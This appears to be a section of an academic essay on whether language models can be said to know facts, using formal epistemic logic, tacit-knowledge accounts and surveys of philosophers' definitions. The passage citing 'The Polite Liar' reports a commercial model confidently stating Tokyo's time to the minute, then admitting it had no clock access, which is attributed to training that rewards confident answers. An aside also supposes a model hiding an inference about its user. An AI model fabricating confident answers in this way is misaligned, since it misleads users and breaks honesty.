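The 1994 definition lets the modeller decide what counts as algorithm and what counts as data. Halpern and colleagues say that there is more than one way to draw this line and that the right choice depends on the application. They add that it isn't always obvious how to divide a whole system into local states either.

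A modeller can treat a language model's weights as the algorithm and the prompt as the data, or treat the general procedure for running a network as the algorithm and both the weights and the prompt as data. Under the second description, fine-tuning gives the model new data instead of a new algorithm. The choice between these descriptions doesn't affect the model's implicit or algorithmic knowledge, because its local state as a whole and its answers are the same under both. It matters much more how much of the machinery around the weights the modeller counts as part of the agent.

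The narrowest choice is a single forward pass. It produces only probabilities, such as 60% for "prime", so someone has to add a rule that turns them into "Yes", "No" or "?". The rule can make a large difference, as Villuri and colleagues found when they moved one model's threshold for saying yes. If the rule is to sample a token, chance determines whether the model has algorithmic knowledge, as it does for an agent that uses the Miller-Rabin test.

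A chain of thought is a less clear case. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, think one can see its results either as statements by the model or as information an algorithm extracts from it. There is good reason to count the chain as the model's own work, because the surrounding software only picks tokens and copies them into the input, which could never produce a factor of 8,633 by itself. Similarly, a student who does her divisions on paper has still found the factor herself.

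The definition of a round determines when the model acquires the knowledge. If each forward pass is a round, the local data are the text so far, and the answer is "?" until the model has written enough of its working. If the whole response is one round, the model has algorithmic knowledge as soon as it reads the question. The formal definition of algorithmic knowledge allows both choices. The first is appropriate for someone who needs an immediate answer, while the second is enough for someone who will only read the final reply.

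Counting tools as part of a model's local algorithm leads to absurd results. A model that can send numbers to a factoring program would already know the factors of every number the program can handle. A model that can search the web would already know whatever it would find there, even if someone posted it after the model's training ended. This would remove the difference between knowing something and being able to look it up. It seems better to treat the factoring program as part of the environment and its reply as a message. The model then knows the factors once the message arrives, like a person who has used a calculator. Unlike the software that copies tokens, the factoring program can find the factors without the model.

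A probe is even further outside the model, which doesn't run it and gives the same answers whether or not anyone has trained one. If the probe is part of the procedure, the agent is the model and the probe together.

Even very simple outside help can reveal something about a model that the model can't find out itself. In an example from Hongler and Emil, a user writes "Elephant" five times in the prompt, then asks the model what it would say if it ignored those words and had to name five random animals. The earlier words still affect the model's answer, so it can't reproduce what it would have said without them. A person can find out by deleting the words and running the model again. The model can't do this because it doesn't control its own prompt, even though the answer comes entirely from the model.

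### Everything that follows from a model's probabilities

Hongler and Emil define a model's knowledge much more broadly than accounts based on probes do. In their terms, a model's *explicit knowledge* consists of the questions it usually answers correctly, such as how many legs an ant has. Its *implicit knowledge* consists of all the answers that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities. In the standard logic, implicit knowledge doesn't depend on any algorithm, but neither definition limits the amount of computation.

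A model gives a probability to a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

These probabilities determine which ten-token continuation of a prompt is most likely, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ candidates. Choosing the most likely token at each step may not find that continuation, because a likely first token can lead only to unlikely second ones. The model therefore has implicit knowledge of the most likely continuation without being able to state it.

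A model that can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones also has implicit knowledge of perfect play, because an algorithm could use the model's answers to search through every possible game. But a short program containing the rules could give the same answers, and the search would then find the perfect moves without the model. By this standard, even a chess rule book has implicit knowledge of perfect play.

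The two examples differ in what the model contributes. Nobody could find the model's most likely continuation without its probabilities, but the chess search is about as hard with the model as without it. The definition itself doesn't distinguish the two examples, though they can be distinguished by comparing the work needed with and without the model, as with extractors.

Hongler and Emil call the resulting range of questions "absurdly large" and advise against testing models on some of them, such as inverting cryptographic functions. They want to use the definition to find tasks that could measure what models can do, such as judging a hint by comparing how well the model predicts the solution with and without it. The definition suits that purpose, but it does not support premise 2, because it does not require the procedure to be the model's own or to finish within the model's resources.

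### Sound under which prompts?

Soundness in the full sense allows no wrong answers about anything. All language models make mistakes, so premise 2 is false of them if "soundly" is meant in that sense. But Halpern and colleagues also mention a restricted version that covers only certain statements and certain local data.

Restricted soundness makes premise 2 more plausible, but a careless restriction makes the premise trivial. If the restriction covers only the prompt on which the model said that 8,633 is composite, the model counts as sound even if it guessed. Someone who wants to use the model should therefore choose the range of prompts to fit that use, before seeing the answers.

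Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, give an example where whether the model counts as knowing a fact depends on the range of questions considered. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box each time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which would work less well for rarer phrases.

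GPT-4 is sound here if the range includes only the first wording, but not if it includes both. Because local algorithms work on sentences, the definition lets a modeller say that GPT-4 knows one statement and is wrong about another, though this is of little use to someone who wants to balance objects.

Replacing soundness with (α, β)-reliability gives a similar result, because α has to hold even in the worst case. With the first wording alone, α could be 1. With both wordings, Yildirim and Paul's samples suggest that α is no more than about 0.2, and adding wordings that GPT-4 handles well would not raise it. To assess average performance instead, one would have to specify how often each wording occurs.

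Differences in wording can be much subtler than this, such as an expression of certainty or doubt. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, a 2026 paper on such expressions, cites earlier research in which they changed how accurately models answered factual questions.

A model should answer "?" to some prompts. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reports a conversation in which a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then admitted that it had no access to the time. DeVilling attributes this to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer a confident answer over "I don't know". One conversation can't show how common the problem is, but if DeVilling is right about the cause, this training makes models more complete, in the technical sense, and less sound.

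We can prove that trial division is sound, but for a language model we usually have only tests. A model that errs on 3% of wordings would still answer correctly under 100 randomly chosen wordings about 5% of the time. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that errors are rare, but it doesn't prove that they never happen. Tests can support a weaker premise 2, that the model is reliable over a stated range of prompts.

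For facts about the world, soundness also depends on which situations the modeller includes. A model's weights are part of its local state, and they depend on the texts used in training. The model implicitly knows that Yoko Ono was John Lennon's spouse only if this is true at every point where it has those weights. If the system includes a run in which the model was trained on the same texts but they were false, the model doesn't know this. To say that the model knows the fact, the modeller must assume that the relevant texts are accurate.

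People who learn from books need a similar assumption, so this objection isn't specific to language models. But it affects the experiments with invented facts. Russ never married Hay, so strictly speaking no model can know where his spouse was born. These experiments test whether a model can work out what its training texts imply, so their results are evidence about its procedure, not examples of knowledge.

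### One mechanism for many wordings

Instead of testing ever more wordings, one could look for something in the model that makes its answers agree. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, does this with an account of *tacit knowledge* that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires less than storing the rule explicitly, but more than behaving as if one followed it. Davies sets three conditions:

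- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism leads from those inputs to those outputs.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs in such a pattern share a property that engages the mechanism.

Budding illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version has memorised each sentence separately, while another uses a single mechanism for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower. The two may give identical answers, but an intervention can distinguish them. Changing the shared mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised sentence affects only that sentence.

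The 1994 definition treats both versions alike, since it doesn't matter how an algorithm arrives at "Yes". Davies's account therefore adds something useful to premise 2. If one mechanism handles the Eiffel Tower in all the sentences tested, that is some reason to expect the right answer in a new one.

Davies thought that networks like today's language models could not meet the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" with slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no single pattern. Budding weakens this condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have representations close to each other, which is true of language models.

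Her evidence for the second condition comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 changed weights in the model GPT-J to alter its answers about single facts. After they changed its answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, the model also gave the new location when they rephrased the prompt. Its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

Budding herself mentions most of the following reasons for caution. The changes did not always carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that changing weights elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism. GPT-J is also an early model. The weaker third condition raises a further problem, because similar representations do not guarantee shared processing. "Ball" and "sphere" presumably have similar representations,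 yet GPT-4 gave opposite answers about them. Researchers therefore have to check each fact separately for a common mechanism.

Tacit knowledge of two facts also doesn't amount to tacit knowledge of what follows from them. A model could have one mechanism for Russ's marriage and another for Hay's birthplace, with nothing to connect them. So Budding's argument is strongest for facts that a model has stored. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the full sense.

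### Belief and reasons

Philosophers usually require more for knowledge than a reliable procedure, and if they are right, premise 1 is false in its everyday sense. One common requirement is belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who argue that a single statement by a model is not enough to attribute a belief to it. They look for whether a supposed belief fits the facts (accuracy), fits the model's other beliefs (coherence), holds up across different subjects (uniformity), and affects what the model does (use).

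In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that one could check in a language model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, whether they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | Condition for a language model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
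| True belief | The statement is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for its answer | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
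| Correct prediction | The model probably has a true belief in the statement and in the relevant statements that follow | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The same answers can count as knowledge under one definition but not another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the first definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. But when Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, its explanation was correct, so it meets the second definition. It also meets the fifth, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

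The first verdict is a poor reason to deny the model knowledge, because a biologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs if she took the question to be about mammals in general. More importantly, this definition brings back logical omniscience, so under it no agent with limited resources knows anything. In practice, Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a sample of consequences.

The second verdict depends on what counts as a rationale. If a model writes that 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can check the multiplication and see that 8,633 is composite. But a rationale for a statement may not be the model's reason for accepting it, since even repeating "Let me think" can improve a model's answers. Establishing that a model has a reason would require showing that its answer depends on the steps it wrote, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

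Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard. Hila accepts that language models can be reliable, but holds that full knowledge requires understanding the grounds for a statement, or at least judging how trustworthy its sources are. On this view, models pass on information whose grounds people established earlier. That fits a recalled fact about John Lennon better than a fact about 8,633, where the model may have produced the grounds itself by dividing. Hila could reply that a model can produce a proof without understanding it, but it is hard to say what test would settle this.

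When Fierro and colleagues asked whether language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were about evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups thought that such models could know something in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The opinions of roughly 90 people in 2024 don't establish who is right, but they show that premise 1 is not an uncontroversial report of how experts use the word "know".

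### Tools and agents

Yildirim and Paul avoid some of this dispute by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A model has *instrumental knowledge* if it succeeds at tasks across a wide enough range of prompts. *Worldly knowledge*, which people have, also requires a world model, an internal representation with the same structure as the things it represents. Someone with worldly knowledge can tell that the ball belongs on the box by working out how the objects would move. A program might translate well with hardly any worldly knowledge.

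Instrumental knowledge is close to the weaker premise 2, since it requires only that answers be "often approximately" true. On worldly knowledge, Yildirim and Paul discuss an experiment with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of randomly chosen legal moves. They could then read the position of every piece from the model's activations, and when they changed the position represented there, the model's predicted moves changed to match. However, this took more than a million training examples for a game with 64 squares. In a study of colour, which is closer to ordinary language, language models' representations correlated only weakly with human perception, at about 0.2.

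Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject both kinds. They compare language models to maps and abacuses. In their view, a map doesn't know the way home because it is a tool people use, not because it lacks information. They also argue that prediction can't lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without realising that the colours come from a traffic light outside.

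The Othello experiment answers part of the argument about causes. The model received only sequences of moves but came to represent the board, which is like discovering the traffic light. This doesn't show that the model understands what it would mean to change the board. But knowing that 8,633 is composite doesn't require understanding causes, so only the argument about tools matters for arithmetic.

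The comparison with an abacus is not quite right there, because a person has to move the beads, whereas a language model chooses its own divisions once someone has asked. Goddu and colleagues would say that the task is still the person's, not the model's. If knowing requires having goals of one's own, this is a serious objection to premise 1, but premise 2 could still be true. The formal accounts can't settle the matter, because the agents they describe don't need goals.

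DeVilling takes a position in between, holding that language models have no beliefs but that what they write still functions as a claim to knowledge. People can judge whether the system had enough evidence for that claim, so they can criticise the answer about the time in Tokyo without deciding whether anything in the model believed it.

### Verdicts on the five cases

The table below applies five accounts to the five ways a fact can be available. It assumes that the model's information implies the fact, so the model has implicit knowledge of it in every row. "The model" includes the software that samples tokens and adds them to the input, but not tools or probes. Algorithmic knowledge here requires an algorithm that is sound over an agreed range of prompts. The last column accepts written steps as a justification, as Fierro and colleagues do. Hila would put "no" in every row of that column,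 and Goddu and colleagues would deny that any row describes knowledge.

| Case and example | Algorithmic knowledge | Capacity to act on the fact (Stalnaker) | Extraction | Tacit knowledge (Davies) | Justified true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated at once: John Lennon's spouse | Yes, if the model also accepts the statement when someone else makes it | Yes, for answering questions | Yes, because asking is enough | Only if one mechanism produces the answer under different wordings | Not on the answer alone, which gives no reason |
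| Reached through steps: 8,633 is composite | Yes after the steps; before them, only if the whole response counts as one round | Yes, for tasks that leave room for the steps | Weak evidence, because anyone can find the factor in 24 divisions without the model | Perhaps of the method, but the model may have no mechanism for this particular result | Yes, if the steps are correct and the answer depends on them |
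| Used but not stated: the user's sex, if the model isn't just hiding it | No, because it doesn't answer "Yes" to the statement | Yes, for writing replies that suit the user | Yes, because its choices between two options reveal the fact | Yes, if one mechanism affects all these replies | No, because the model doesn't accept the statement |
| Recognised but not produced: a name it can only pick from a list | Yes, if it would also reject each wrong name; the definition doesn't require it to produce the right one | Yes for choosing a name, no for supplying one | Yes, if someone can list the candidates | Unclear, because it may only be excluding the other names | No, because picking a name gives no reason for it |
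| Recovered only from outside: the maker of the Volvo B58 | No, because the probe is not part of the model's algorithm | No, because nothing the model does depends on the fact | In part: nobody could calculate the maker without the model, but the probe only ranks names that someone supplies | No, unless changing the activations changes what the model does | No, because the model accepts wrong makers just as readily |
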